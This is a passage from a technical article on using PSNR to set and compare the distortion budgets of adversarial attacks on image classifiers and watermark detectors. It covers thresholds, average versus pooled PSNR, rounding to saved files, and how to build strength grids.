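The test with the added distance term is the best evidence that distortion itself matters, because it left the optimiser, the source model and the final loss unchanged. The test at a fixed RMSE of 15 is less convincing than its flat lines make it look. An RMSE of 15 under a limit of 16 means that the mean squared change is 225 out of a possible 256, or 88%. Nearly every colour value must then change by 16 or close to it, so the attacks can differ in little except the sign of each change. A test at an RMSE of 8 would have left them much more room to differ.

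The choice of attacks also limits the result. The seven attacks apply different optimisers to the same gradients. Many stronger transfer attacks resize or shift the image between iterations, but none of these seven does, and FGSM appears only in the discussion. The experiment therefore shows that much of the apparent advantage of one optimiser over another came from extra distortion, but not that all gains in transfer do. Some newer attacks succeed far more often than PGD at almost the same PSNR. Extra distortion also doesn't always help, since Dai and colleagues' modified momentum attack reduced RMSE by a quarter without succeeding less often.

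Tests on commercial image-recognition services also support the main finding. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that ranking attacks by ℓ2 norm gave roughly the same order as ranking them by misclassification rate. It then tested crude perturbations, made without explicit gradient information, that had the largest ℓ2 norm allowed by a pixel limit of 0.1. Changing every value by the full 0.1 gives a PSNR of 20 dB. These perturbations caused misclassification in 39.1% of cases on Google's service, 36.7% on Baidu's, 25.4% on Aliyun's and 16.5% on Amazon's, more than many proper attacks achieved with the same pixel limit. Someone comparing by pixel limit alone would have ranked them above those attacks.

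### One scale for unlike attacks

The attacks discussed so far all have a pixel limit, but attacks with the same limit can distort an image by very different amounts. Many other attacks have no pixel limit. A filter has a strength factor, random noise has a standard deviation, and a colour shift has an amount per colour. PSNR puts them all on one scale. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels has a PSNR of about 30.1 dB, and so does FGSM at 8/255. A tint that raises red by 10 levels and lowers blue by 10 has an RMSE of √(200/3) ≈ 8.2 and a PSNR of 29.9 dB.

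Warnecke and Rieck used PSNR to compare their edge filter with noise because the filter's largest change depends on the sharpest edge in a picture, so a pixel limit would mostly measure that edge. They compared success rates at matched PSNRs, and also PSNRs at matched success rates. On each of the three networks, both comparisons ranked the filter and noise in the same order.

However, they used noise that only darkens pixels, because the edge filter does the same. They drew Gaussian values, dropped the signs and subtracted the result from the image. Before clipping, this noise has the same mean square as ordinary Gaussian noise, but 2/π of it, or 64%, comes from an even darkening of the whole picture, by about 20 levels at 20 dB. A classifier may tolerate even darkening better than grain, in which case ordinary noise at the same PSNR would have been a harder baseline for the filter to beat.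 Matching PSNR ensures equal squared error, but the evaluator still has to choose a sensible baseline.

The PSNR level can also change how well an attack transfers between networks. Warnecke and Rieck trained filters on one network and tested them on another. On VGG-13, the filter trained on ResNet-50 reached 93% of the success of VGG-13's own filter at 20 dB, but only 50% at 30 dB. A claim that these filters transfer well should therefore state the PSNR.

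*Pasadena* (2020), which hides an attack in the removal of noise from photographs, compared attacks whose strength settings differ even more. Its own attack has a threshold, a second has a weight, which the study varied from 0.01 to 100, and a third has a maximum number of changed pixels, which ranged from 5,000 to 50,000. These settings cannot be equated, so the study varied each one separately and compared success rates against image quality, with a form of PSNR among its measures.

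### Fixed power and a fixed formula

The mean squared value of a signal is its power, so fixing the PSNR fixes the power of the perturbation. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) rely on this in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, which compares methods for watermarking, or hiding a signal in a picture so that a detector can later recognise it. They test Broken-Arrows, an older method from classical signal processing, against two recent neural-network methods, Videoseal and TrustMark. A stronger watermark is easier to detect and harder to erase, so without a fixed PSNR a method could score better just by changing the picture more.

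To prevent this, Gesny and Giboulot subtract the original from each marked picture to isolate the watermark, scale it to a PSNR of exactly 42 dB, and add it back to the original. For their 1024 by 1024 pixel pictures, the scaled watermark has an ℓ2 norm of √3,145,728 · 10^(−42/20) ≈ 14.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, or an RMSE of about 2 levels. Their printed formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent. They know of measures closer to human perception, but prefer a fixed signal power to be fair with respect to detectability.

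They then use PSNR to compare attacks that try to erase the watermark, because these attacks, which range from gradient steps to passing the picture through an image generator, share no strength setting. An attacker who knew everything about the detector could erase Videoseal's mark at a PSNR of about 60 dB. The best possible attack on Broken-Arrows had to go down to about 40 dB to succeed on every picture, which is ten times the RMSE. Without a common measure of distortion, readers would see only that both attacks succeeded.

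The argument that more power makes success more likely is stronger for watermarks than for adversarial perturbations. A watermark detector tests for a known signal, which is easier to detect when it is larger. A classifier's response to a perturbation depends heavily on the perturbation's direction, and the evidence linking power to success comes from experiments like those of Chen and colleagues.

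PSNR also takes little computation. It has no trained parts, so everyone who uses the same peak and the same colour values gets the same number. LPIPS compares features that a neural network computes for the two pictures, so its values depend on which network the evaluator picks. Attacks can also fool such a network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* computes perturbations against LPIPS and tries them on other similarity measures. Kuznetsov and colleagues attacked VMAF in a similar way, using a minimum PSNR to limit their changes. PSNR has weaknesses too, such as allowing large changes in a few places, but these follow from a short formula, so an evaluator can plan for them.

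### The rule in watermarking

Watermarking researchers had settled on this way of comparing methods by 1999. Kutter and Petitcolas (1999), in *A fair benchmark for image watermarking systems*, start from the trade-off between a watermark's robustness and its visibility. They complain that several papers plot robustness against the strength of the erasing attack without reporting the visual quality of the marked images.

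Their remedy was to embed each watermark at the strongest setting that has no annoying effects, apply a standard set of distortions such as compression, rotation and cropping, and then try to read the watermark. The setting had to keep a computed quality rating of at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means people can perceive the change but do not find it annoying. They took the rating from a model of human vision. They rejected PSNR for this purpose, partly because it correlates poorly with what people see, and warned that it is unsuitable when methods alter different colour channels.

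Later that year, Petitcolas and Anderson (1999), in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*, stated the procedure with PSNR instead. For each picture, they used the strongest watermark that kept the PSNR above 38 dB, which means an RMSE of at most 3.2 levels. A minimum PSNR for attacks is the same rule, except that theirs applied to each picture and not to an average. The rule requires a watermark strength that the evaluator can adjust. SureSign, one of the commercial programs they tested, had no strength control, so they ran it at its default and set its results apart in the table.

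Petitcolas and Anderson admit that PSNR takes no account of human vision and call it probably the worst-case measure for the systems they tested. They blame it for the poor results on a well-known test picture of a baboon, whose dense fur could presumably have hidden a stronger mark. However, they also note that a quality measure based on a particular model of vision might favour watermarking methods built on the same model. A limit on LPIPS would likewise favour attacks that reduce LPIPS as they run.

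The objection to PSNR persisted. In *Attack modelling*, Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001) call it inadequate for comparing watermarks. They added the same white noise to two pictures, giving both a PSNR of about 31.7 dB, and computed an error score from a model of visibility. One picture scored 4.15, just above their limit of 4.1 for good quality, and the other scored 9.07. They kept the benchmark's overall design but proposed a different measure of quality for it. Both sides agreed that distortion should be held equal before comparing methods, but they disagreed about how to measure it.

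### How common the rule is for adversarial attacks

Few papers on adversarial attacks set the strength of each attack by a minimum average PSNR. Far more, including some from late 2026, fix ε and report PSNR afterwards, if at all. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), which tests methods for tracing generated images to their source, sets ε to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels and then measures PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS on the saved files.

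*RefSR-Adv* (2026) comes closer to setting a minimum PSNR. It attacks models that enlarge a blurred picture with the help of a sharp reference picture. A larger pixel limit ε always made the attack more damaging, but the study chose 8/255 as the best balance because the PSNR was still above 35 dB. That pixel limit alone guarantees only 30.1 dB. At 2/255 and 4/255, one model's results had PSNRs of 46.5 and 40.9 dB, each between 4 and 5 dB above the minimum guaranteed by the pixel limit. But the study used PSNR to choose the limit for its own attack, not to match several attacks.

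Warnecke and Rieck matched their filters at about 20 dB but did not require a minimum. Kuznetsov and colleagues enforced a minimum on individual video frames, not on an average. All the parts of the procedure are already in use, but readers may not know the combined rule, so an evaluator who uses it should state the threshold, the averaging and the selection step in full.

### The case for keeping ε

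A pixel limit applies to every colour value of every image, but an average PSNR does not. A picture at 30 dB can have 50 black pixels turned white, as the previous section showed. An average over many pictures can also hide a few that are badly distorted. A pixel limit is also easy to enforce and check. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* confirms that all 6,400 of its saved pictures stay within their limits.

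Certified defences also need norms, because each one proves that no perturbation within a stated norm limit can change the model's answer for a given picture. An ℓ2 guarantee converts directly to PSNR. For example, a limit of 0.5 on a 32 by 32 colour picture covers every perturbation with a PSNR of at least 40.9 dB. A guarantee for a pixel limit converts poorly, since on a 224 by 224 picture only a PSNR of 81.9 dB or more ensures that no colour value has moved by more than 8 levels. An average PSNR over many pictures does not correspond to a guarantee for any one of them.

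Most published success rates for PGD and related attacks were measured under a pixel limit, so an evaluator who reports only PSNR-matched results can't compare them with those figures. *The Power of Decaying Steps* describes norms as a good compromise between simplicity, mathematical tractability and practical use, even though it considers one shared pixel limit a problematic basis for comparison.

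A minimum PSNR belongs in comparisons between attacks much more than in tests of a defence. Supporters of ε can argue that a shared pixel limit is fair because every attack may change each pixel by up to 16 levels, so FGSM deserves credit for using the full amount when another attack uses only 7 on average. That argument holds when testing a defence against any change of up to 16 levels, because the evaluator needs the strongest attack within the limit, regardless of how much of the limit it uses. But an evaluator who claims that a new attack finds better directions than an old one has to rule out that it merely moves further. Chen and colleagues have this kind of comparison in mind when they object to attacks that gain by exploiting the rules.

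### Using both limits

The two limits are compatible, and Chen and colleagues recommend using both: hold the ℓ2 norm equal under a fixed pixel limit, or at least report the RMSE. In practice, an evaluator can require a minimum average PSNR and also set a cap on the pixel limit. Take a minimum of 30 dB, a cap of 16/255 and the typical RMSEs given above, and assume that each attack's RMSE stays the same fraction of its pixel limit:

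| Attack | RMSE as a share of ε | Largest ε with at least 30 dB | Largest ε with the cap as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.44 | 18/255 | 16/255 |
| PGD with momentum | 0.75 | 10/255 | 10/255 |
| FGSM | 1.00 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

The cap stops PGD from using its low average change to make larger changes to individual pixels, while the PSNR minimum keeps the other attacks from spreading large changes over the whole picture. The cap also keeps the PSNR of every picture, not just the average, at or above 24.0 dB. For filters and other attacks without a pixel limit, a cap may exclude even weak settings because of one sharp edge. Reporting the largest change beside the PSNR is then more useful than limiting it.

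*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) compares attacks under a slightly different joint limit. Each attack may change the colour values by an average of 4 levels in absolute terms, and by no more than about 12 levels at any one place in the picture. The paper's attack steers changes towards the areas to which the model is most sensitive. On ten models trained to resist attacks, it raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three comparable attacks. It placed 19% to 30% of its total change in the most sensitive tenth of the picture, compared with about 11% for the others.

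An ℓ1 limit on the average absolute change does not fix the PSNR. If every value moves by 4 levels, the RMSE is 4 and the PSNR is 36.1 dB. If a third of the values move by 12 levels and the rest don't change, the average is still 4, but the RMSE is 6.9 and the PSNR is 31.3 dB. An attack that concentrates its changes can therefore have a higher RMSE than other attacks under the same limits, and some of its gain could come from that higher RMSE. Replacing the ℓ1 limit with a minimum PSNR, while keeping the caps, would test this.

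## Setting the threshold and computing the average

An evaluator who requires a minimum average PSNR has to choose a threshold in decibels and decide how to compute the average. Published thresholds range from 20 to 55 dB. The RMSE at 20 dB is 56 times the RMSE at 55 dB, so the threshold largely determines which attacks can meet it at a useful strength.

### Thresholds in published work

At the low end, Warnecke and Rieck describe their filters' changes as hardly noticeable, with a PSNR above 20 dB. At 20 dB, the RMSE is 25.5 levels, a tenth of the full range.

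Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression*, attacked six neural networks that compress pictures, making the decompressed pictures worse or the files up to 19 times larger. They set pixel limits of 7/255 for an iterative form of FGSM and 0.03 for PGD because these correspond to a PSNR of around 30 dB, but they do not explain why 30 dB is the right level. The two limits guarantee at least 31.2 and 30.5 dB respectively, so the 30 dB figure is probably just the pixel limits converted to PSNR and rounded. They say they chose an FGSM step size of 0.0001 to keep the noise invisible, but the step size limits only the change in each iteration, and 275 steps in the same direction use up the whole pixel limit.

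*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel, 2018) tested compression as a defence, at PSNRs of 23, 25, 28 and 31 dB, "chosen arbitrarily by visually judging the image quality". The PSNR compares the attacked picture with its compressed version, so it doesn't limit the attack. Against FGSM with a limit of five levels, compressing to 25 dB with JPEG2000 raised a classifier's accuracy from 22.1% to 57.7%. The RMSE at 25 dB is 14.3 levels, nearly three times the most that this attack could change any value, so using 25 dB as a threshold for attacks would allow far more distortion than this attack caused.

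A stricter common rule of thumb is that two images are virtually indistinguishable at 40 dB or more, according to *Wavelet Based Image Coding Schemes* (2012). The rule comes from image compression and doesn't specify a screen, viewing distance or type of picture.

Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025), in *T-MLA*, set still higher targets of 50 and 55 dB, also for attacks on neural networks that compress pictures. Their attack splits a picture into coarse shapes and progressively finer detail, and puts most of its changes where the detail is weak. It pursues two PSNR targets at once. The attacked picture should be within 2 dB of 50 or 55 dB, depending on the network, and the picture that the network rebuilds from it should be within 2 dB of 25 dB, which means visible damage. Kalmykov and colleagues chose the highest input target at which the optimisation still converged, which was 55 dB for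 two networks and 50 dB for the third. These targets therefore reflect what this attack can achieve on those particular networks.

The attack's loss includes the absolute difference between the actual and the target PSNR. With a target of 55 dB, an image at 58 dB therefore incurs the same penalty as one at 52 dB, whereas a minimum of 55 dB would penalise only the image at 52 dB.

| Source | PSNR | RMSE in levels (computed) | Reason for the number |
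|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and Rieck | 20 dB | 25.5 | Own look at the pictures |
| Aydemir and colleagues | 23 to 31 dB | 18.1 to 7.2 | Own look at the pictures (for compression) |
| Zhu and colleagues | about 30 dB | 8.1 | None given |
| *RefSR-Adv* | 35 dB | 4.5 | Balance between damage and quality |
| *Wavelet Based Image Coding Schemes* | 40 dB | 2.6 | Rule of thumb |
| Gesny and Giboulot | 42 dB | 2.0 | Equal watermark power; no reason for 42 itself |
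| Kalmykov and colleagues | 50 and 55 dB | 0.8 and 0.5 | Highest target at which the attack converged |

Most of these numbers are conventions, and none of the stated reasons is based on a test of what viewers notice. An evaluator can still use one to compare results with earlier work, but should call it a convention rather than the point at which changes become visible.

### Choosing a threshold

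Anyone who sets a threshold to keep changes invisible should state who is meant to miss them and under what conditions. A moderator who glances at an uploaded photograph for two seconds, without the original, will miss much more than an analyst who can switch between the two versions at high magnification. Some comparisons can allow visible changes. Kutter and Petitcolas, for instance, accepted watermarks that people could see but did not find annoying.

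The evaluator can then run a small visibility check at a few candidate values, such as 28, 32, 36 and 40 dB. For each value and each attack, ten people look at 20 pairs of pictures from the test set, including some with clear sky or a white background. Each pair contains an original and its attacked version in random order, and the person has to say which one was attacked. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time. If the intended audience would never have the original, it is more realistic to show single pictures, half of them attacked, and ask whether each one looks altered. A few pairs at 20 dB help identify people who aren't paying attention.

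Ten people and 20 pairs give 200 answers for each attack at each value. If everyone guesses, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a result of 52% correct is compatible with a true rate of up to about 59%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because answers from the same person or about the same picture tend to be alike. A check of this size can rule out an obvious change but can't prove that nobody sees any change.

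The evaluator should set a pass mark in advance, for example at most 60% correct, and use the lowest PSNR at which every attack passes. If people are right in 81% of cases at 28 dB, 66% at 32 dB, 55% at 36 dB and 51% at 40 dB, the threshold is 36 dB. The evaluator should test every attack because attacks with equal PSNR can differ in visibility, and should repeat the check for each new type of picture. *An Algorithm for Repairing Low-Quality Video Enhancement Techniques Based on Trained Filter* (2011) cites evidence that PSNR is a reliable guide to video quality only while the content and the compression method stay the same.

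All this has to happen before anyone looks at the success rates. Otherwise the evaluator could pick the threshold at which a favoured attack does best.

### Average and pooled PSNR

Video researchers calculate a single PSNR for a sequence in two ways. *A Survey of Multimedia Streaming in LTE Cellular Networks* (2018) computes a PSNR for each frame and takes the mean. *Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* (2009) averages the squared error over the whole sequence, then converts the result to decibels. For a set of attacked images, the first method gives the average PSNR and the second gives the pooled PSNR.

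The average is never lower than the pooled value. Take N images of the same size, with mean squared errors M₁ to M_N that are all above zero. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them, so

average PSNR = (1/N) · Σ 10 · log₁₀(255² / Mᵢ) = 10 · log₁₀(255² / G)

where G is the geometric mean of the errors, the N-th root of their product. The pooled PSNR uses their ordinary mean A:

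pooled PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / A)

The remaining step is to show that G ≤ A. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1. Setting t = Mᵢ/A and averaging both sides over all images gives ln(G/A) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. So G ≤ A, which means the average PSNR is at least as high as the pooled PSNR. The two PSNRs are equal only if every image has the same error.

If half the images have a PSNR of 40 dB and half have a PSNR of 20 dB, the average PSNR is 30.0 dB. Their mean squared errors are 6.5 and 650.25, which average 328.4, so the pooled PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 328.4) ≈ 23.0 dB. The images at 20 dB contribute 99% of the squared error, so they largely determine the pooled value.

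The gap between the average and the pooled value depends on how widely the PSNR varies between images. If the values roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s decibels, the gap is about 0.115 · s² dB. It can be negligible for PGD, which Kalmykov and colleagues ran against one network at an average of 40.15 dB with a standard deviation of only 0.02 dB. The PSNR varies much more for edits that depend on the content of the picture. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* reports 32.61 dB with a standard deviation of 5.12 dB for pictures that were blurred and then compressed as JPEGs. By the formula, the gap is 3.0 dB and the pooled value is about 29.6 dB, so this edit would meet a 30 dB threshold if it were applied to the average but not if it were applied to the pooled value. Attacks that use filters are likely to have a similar spread.

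Software defaults may determine whether an evaluator gets a pooled PSNR or an average over images. Dai and colleagues computed PSNR with torchmetrics, a widely used Python library. By default, its PSNR measure adds up the squared error over all the images it receives, which gives a pooled value. To get the average, an evaluator has to compute the PSNR of each image separately.

Keeping the separate values also lets readers check the summary. Kalmykov and colleagues print a PSNR for every picture, and the values for 24 standard test photographs average 55.0 dB. One of their summary tables instead lists 55.82 dB for their attack on those photographs, which is its average over three picture collections. In the same table, a stronger version of PGD did about as much damage to the rebuilt pictures at 42.1 dB, so the advantage of their attack on these photographs is about 13 dB rather than almost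 14.

### What passes under each rule

Averaging PSNR in decibels lets an attack offset large changes to hard images with slightly smaller changes to easy ones. Raising an easy image from 45 to 46 dB lowers its RMSE by only 0.16 levels, but it allows a hard image to drop from 20 to 19 dB, which raises its RMSE by 3.1 levels. This can happen unintentionally. An attack that stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer will leave easy images at a high PSNR, so the average can still meet the minimum when other images are heavily distorted.

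Each of these sets of 100 images meets a threshold of 30 dB under the rule beside it:

| Rule | A set that passes |
|---|---|
| Average PSNR | 90 images at 32 dB, 10 at 12 dB |
| Pooled PSNR | 90 unchanged images, 10 at 20 dB |
| Minimum for every image | 100 images at 30 dB, each with all its changes in one corner |
| 5th percentile | 95 images at 30 dB, 5 with any amount of distortion |

At 12 dB the RMSE is 64 levels, a quarter of the full range. A pooled rule would reject the first set, whose pooled PSNR is 21.6 dB. It is stricter because low distortion on easy images does little to offset high distortion on the others. If half the images are at 40 dB, the other half can go down to 27.2 dB under a pooled threshold of 30 dB, compared with 20 dB if the same threshold applies to the average PSNR.

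Requiring every image to meet the minimum prevents such trades. This works well if the evaluator can set the strength separately for each image, as Petitcolas and Anderson did with watermarks. If all images share one setting, the image with the lowest PSNR determines it. The lowest PSNR among 1,000 images is usually lower than the lowest among 100, so a larger test set would force the evaluator to use a weaker attack.

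Even this rule allows an attack to concentrate its changes in part of an image. *Fidelity-Constrained Anchoring for Black-Box Denoisers* (2026) addresses a related problem in noise removal. The method mixes a noisy image with a denoised version, using as much of the denoised version as a limit on the mean squared error allows. An average over the whole image is too coarse, so the method computes the error in a small area around each pixel. Using a share α of the denoised version multiplies every change by α and the mean squared error by α². If the full change has a mean squared error of M and the limit is T, the largest permitted share is √(T/M), or 1 if the full change is already within the limit. For an attack with a minimum of 30 dB, the same calculation would halve the changes in a patch at 24 dB. The evaluator would then have to test the image again, since the weakened perturbation might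 no longer fool the model.

A low percentile is less sensitive to a single odd image. If the 5th percentile has to be at least 30 dB, up to 5% of the images can have any amount of distortion, but those images can add at most five percentage points to the success rate. A percentile is therefore useful alongside the average, and an evaluator could require an average of at least 30 dB and a 5th percentile of at least 27 dB. The percentile condition rarely matters for attacks like PGD, whose PSNR hardly varies between images, but for filters and attacks that stop early it can exclude settings that the average alone would accept.

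### Unchanged and failed images

An image that an attack leaves unchanged has an infinite PSNR, and one such image makes the whole average infinite. This happens when the model was already wrong and the attack skipped the image, or when the attack failed and returned the original. Many programs avoid the infinity by capping the PSNR, and the cap can decide the result. Take nine images at 28 dB and one unchanged image:

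| Treatment of the unchanged image | Result |
|---|---|
| PSNR capped at 100 dB | 35.2 dB |
| PSNR capped at 80 dB | 33.2 dB |
| PSNR capped at 48.1 dB | 30.0 dB |
| RMSE averaged, then converted to decibels | 28.9 dB |
| Pooled PSNR | 28.5 dB |
| Image left out | 28.0 dB |

All nine changed images are below 30 dB, yet each of the three caps raises the average to 30 dB or more. The 80 dB cap is easy to miss because it comes from the 0.00000001 that programs often add to the mean squared error on the 0 to 1 scale. The 48.1 dB cap follows from a definition in *Improving spatial domain based image formation through compressed sensing* (2020) that treats any mean squared error below 1 as 1. That study uses 16-bit images, for which the same rule gives a cap of 96.3 dB.

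*First line of defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2024) avoids the infinity in another way. The researchers wanted to measure how much adversarial noise the first layer of a network removes, and some of their differences were zero. To compute their modified PSNR, they take the inverse ratio for each image, its RMSE divided by its peak, then average these ratios over all images and invert the result. An unchanged image then contributes zero to the average instead of infinity.

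The result is a plain ratio, so an evaluator has to take 20 · log₁₀ of it before comparing it with a threshold in decibels. For the images at 40 and 20 dB, the RMSEs are 2.55 and 25.5, with a mean of 14.0. Dividing a peak of 255 by this mean gives 18.2, or 25.2 dB. With a fixed peak, the value in decibels always lies between the pooled PSNR and the average PSNR, here 23.0 and 30.0 dB. However, Suresh and colleagues use each image's own peak, so their measure also varies with brightness. An unchanged image still raises the result a little, as the table shows.

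The average also depends on which images it includes. Suppose a model already gets 20 of 100 images wrong. The attack skips those 20, succeeds on 60 at an average of 32 dB, and fails on the other 20 even though it distorts them down to 26 dB. The average is 32.0 dB over the successes and 30.5 dB over all attacked images. Over all 100 images, with the skipped ones capped at 48.1 dB, it is 34.0 dB. Of these three averages, only the one over all attacked images falls below a 31 dB threshold.

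Averaging over successes makes attacks that succeed only on easy images look better than they are, and it compares different attacks on different images. Yao's median PSNR, which is computed over successes, describes successful attacks well but is less suitable for choosing a strength. Averaging over every image understates the distortion because it includes the skipped images. It is usually best to average over the attacked images, use the same ones for every attack, and base the success rate on them too. In the example, that rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

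Some attacks return the original image whenever they fail. With a cap, these failures would raise the average and so allow stronger changes to the other images. If an attack fails on 30 of 100 images and the cap is 60 dB, the other 70 need to average only 17.1 dB for the overall average to reach 30 dB. The evaluator can avoid this by having the attack keep the last perturbation it tried. If the program doesn't allow that, it is better to leave the unchanged images out of the average, count them as failures in the success rate, and report how many there were.

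### Measuring the saved file

Saving a picture as an 8-bit file rounds each colour value by up to half a level. If these rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, their mean square is 1/12 and their RMSE is 0.289 levels, which gives a PSNR of 20 · log₁₀(255 / 0.289) ≈ 58.9 dB. A perturbation with a PSNR near 58.9 dB is therefore about as large as the rounding error.

At a threshold of 30 dB, rounding adds about 0.08 to a mean squared error of 65, which lowers the PSNR by less than 0.01 dB. At 50 dB, rounding lowers it by about half a decibel. Dai and colleagues computed PSNR on values between 0 and 1, and whether they rounded first makes no practical difference at the 25.6 to 28.6 dB they measured.

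The 55.82 dB that Kalmykov and colleagues report corresponds to an RMSE of 0.41 levels. If every colour value had changed by 0.41 levels, rounding would undo the attack completely. If the changes instead follow a bell curve with the same RMSE, about 23% of them exceed half a level and become changes of one full level or, very rarely, two, while the rest disappear. The saved picture then has a PSNR of about 54.6 dB, close to the original figure, but its perturbation is rather different. A similar PSNR before and after saving therefore does not prove that the attack still works. The algorithm that Kalmykov and colleagues published keeps colour values within the valid range but does not round them, so it is unclear how well the attack would work from an ordinary image file.

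*DMS* (2024) reports that after rounding, only 24.6% of the pictures made with the Carlini–Wagner attack still fooled the Inception-v3 classifier, compared with 96.1% of those made with PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so a slight disturbance can undo it. PGD had a limit of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, which allows changes of 76 levels. Its pictures may have survived because the changes were large, not because PGD in general withstands rounding.

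Dropping the decimals did much less harm than rounding, and 82.0% of the Carlini–Wagner pictures still worked. This is probably because rounding turns a value of 99.7 back into the original 100, while dropping the decimals turns it into 99, which is a larger change. If half of all values move down a full level, the PSNR is about 51.1 dB. Common ways of converting decimals to whole numbers in Python drop the decimals, so an evaluator who wants rounding has to specify it. *DMS* proposes using the gradient to round each value up or down, whichever hurts the model more. This raised the survival rate to 96.3%, but it can also enlarge the changes, which is another reason to compute PSNR from the file.

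*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* tests its source detector against attackers who try to hide where a picture came from. It saves every attacked picture as an 8-bit PNG, which stores whole-number pixel levels without loss, and then recomputes every measure, including the detector's performance, from the stored files. For these attacks, it averages the squared error and converts the result to decibels, which gives a pooled PSNR. It lists the PSNR of unattacked pictures as infinite. The paper's figures for blurred and compressed pictures are averages of separate PSNR values, so readers can't compare the two sets directly.

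Measuring stored files also makes the smallest perturbations easier to interpret. With a pixel limit of 1/255, every colour value has changed by one level or not at all, so the mean squared error equals the share of values that changed. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector reached 50.66 dB at this limit, so about 56% of the values changed. A second attack, which adjusts the strength of coarse and fine detail, reached 48.39 dB, or about 94%.

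The attack with full knowledge still worked after the pictures were saved. It lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.9999 to 0.31. The AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a picture from the right model above one from another source, so guessing would give 0.5. The attack that changed 94% of the values lowered the AUROC only to 0.9997.

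## Building the strength grid and selecting a setting for each attack

With a threshold and an averaging rule in place, the evaluator still has to find the setting at which each attack just meets the threshold. The steps are the same for every attack:

1. Choose the one parameter that will control the attack's strength, such as the pixel limit ε for PGD. Fix everything else, including the number of iterations, the random seed and the model used to compute the attack.
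2. Set the strength grid. Its weakest setting should clearly meet the threshold and its strongest should clearly miss it.
3. Set aside calibration images that resemble the test images but don't overlap with them.
4. Attack the calibration images at every setting, save the results as image files, and compute each image's PSNR from its file.
5. Average the PSNRs at each setting and select the strongest setting whose average is at or above the threshold.
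6. Write the selected setting down and don't change it again.
7. Attack the test images at that setting. Report the success rate and the average PSNR on these images together, as the attack's operating point.

If the strongest setting on the grid still meets the threshold, the evaluator has to extend the grid. For attacks with a pixel limit, every limit up to 8/255 is guaranteed to meet a 30 dB threshold, so the search can start at 8/255 and move up.

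The selection in step 5 uses only distortion, so a success rate that is high by chance on the calibration images can't influence it. Separate test images are still necessary for attacks that learn from images. Warnecke and Rieck, for example, trained their filters on 5,000 images and measured success on 5,000 others. Testing on separate images also shows whether the selected setting keeps its PSNR.

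The number of calibration images needed depends on how much the PSNR varies between images. Kalmykov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.02 dB for PGD against one network, so ten images are enough in that case. For the blurred and compressed pictures, with a standard deviation of 5.12 dB, 100 images give a standard error of about 0.5 dB, and reducing it to 0.2 dB takes about 650. If the test images then average 29.8 dB instead of 30, the evaluator should report 29.8. Calibrating to a slightly higher value, such as 30.2 dB, makes it less likely that the average will fall below the minimum.

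### One parameter per attack

Many attacks have several settings that affect distortion. If two settings vary at once, many combinations can give the same PSNR but different success rates, so "the strongest setting" no longer has a clear meaning.

*Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2024) compared ways of defending neural networks that rate a picture's quality without comparing it to the original. The study aligned the strengths of 14 very different attacks on these networks by varying one parameter in each and keeping the others at their original values. In seven attacks the parameter was the learning rate, which controls how far each iteration moves the picture. It was ε in four attacks, the amplitude of the perturbation in two, and the number of changed pixels in one. Each attack ran at a weak, a medium and a strong setting.

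The best defences were the same at all three strengths, although defences generally did worse against stronger attacks. The exact level therefore mattered little for ranking defences, but rankings of attacks may be less stable. The study lists its restriction to a single parameter per attack as a limitation. The version that Gushchin and colleagues published in 2025 compares 30 defences instead of 25.

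The choice of parameter also determines how quickly PSNR falls along the grid:

| Parameter | Effect of doubling it on the mean squared error | Fall in PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| ε, if the RMSE stays the same fraction of it | 4 times as large | 6.02 dB |
| Factor that multiplies a finished perturbation | 4 times as large, less with clipping | 6.02 dB or less |
| Number of changed pixels, each changed by a similar amount | 2 times as large | 3.01 dB |
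| Number of iterations at a fixed step size, before values reach ε | Roughly 2 to 4 times as large | About 3 to 6 dB |

### Spacing the grid in decibels

If the RMSE stays the same fraction of ε, going from ε₁ to ε₂ lowers the PSNR by

20 · log₁₀(ε₂ / ε₁)

The difference in PSNR between two settings depends only on their ratio, so equal steps in ε change the PSNR by unequal amounts. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) used an evenly spaced grid in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* to study how well attacks transfer between classifiers trained under different conditions. They tried every ε from 0.01 to 0.30 on the 0 to 1 scale, in steps of 0.01. The step from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the PSNR by 6.0 dB, while the step from 0.29 to 0.30 lowers it by 20 · log₁₀(0.30 / 0.29) ≈ 0.3 dB.

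Such a grid is too coarse at low strengths for a threshold of 30 dB. Only three of its 30 settings (0.01, 0.02 and 0.03) are certain to pass, with floors of 40.0, 34.0 and 30.5 dB. The other 27 have floors between 10.5 and 28.0 dB.

For steps of d decibels, each setting should be 10^(d/20) times the one before. The ratio is 1.122 for 1 dB, 1.259 for 2 dB and almost exactly 2 for 6 dB. Starting at 8 levels, a 1 dB grid runs 8.0, 9.0, 10.1, 11.3, 12.7, 14.2, 16.0, 17.9 and 20.1. Thirty settings with a constant ratio would cover the range from 0.01 to 0.30 in steps of about 1.0 dB and would take the same amount of computation as the 30 equal steps.

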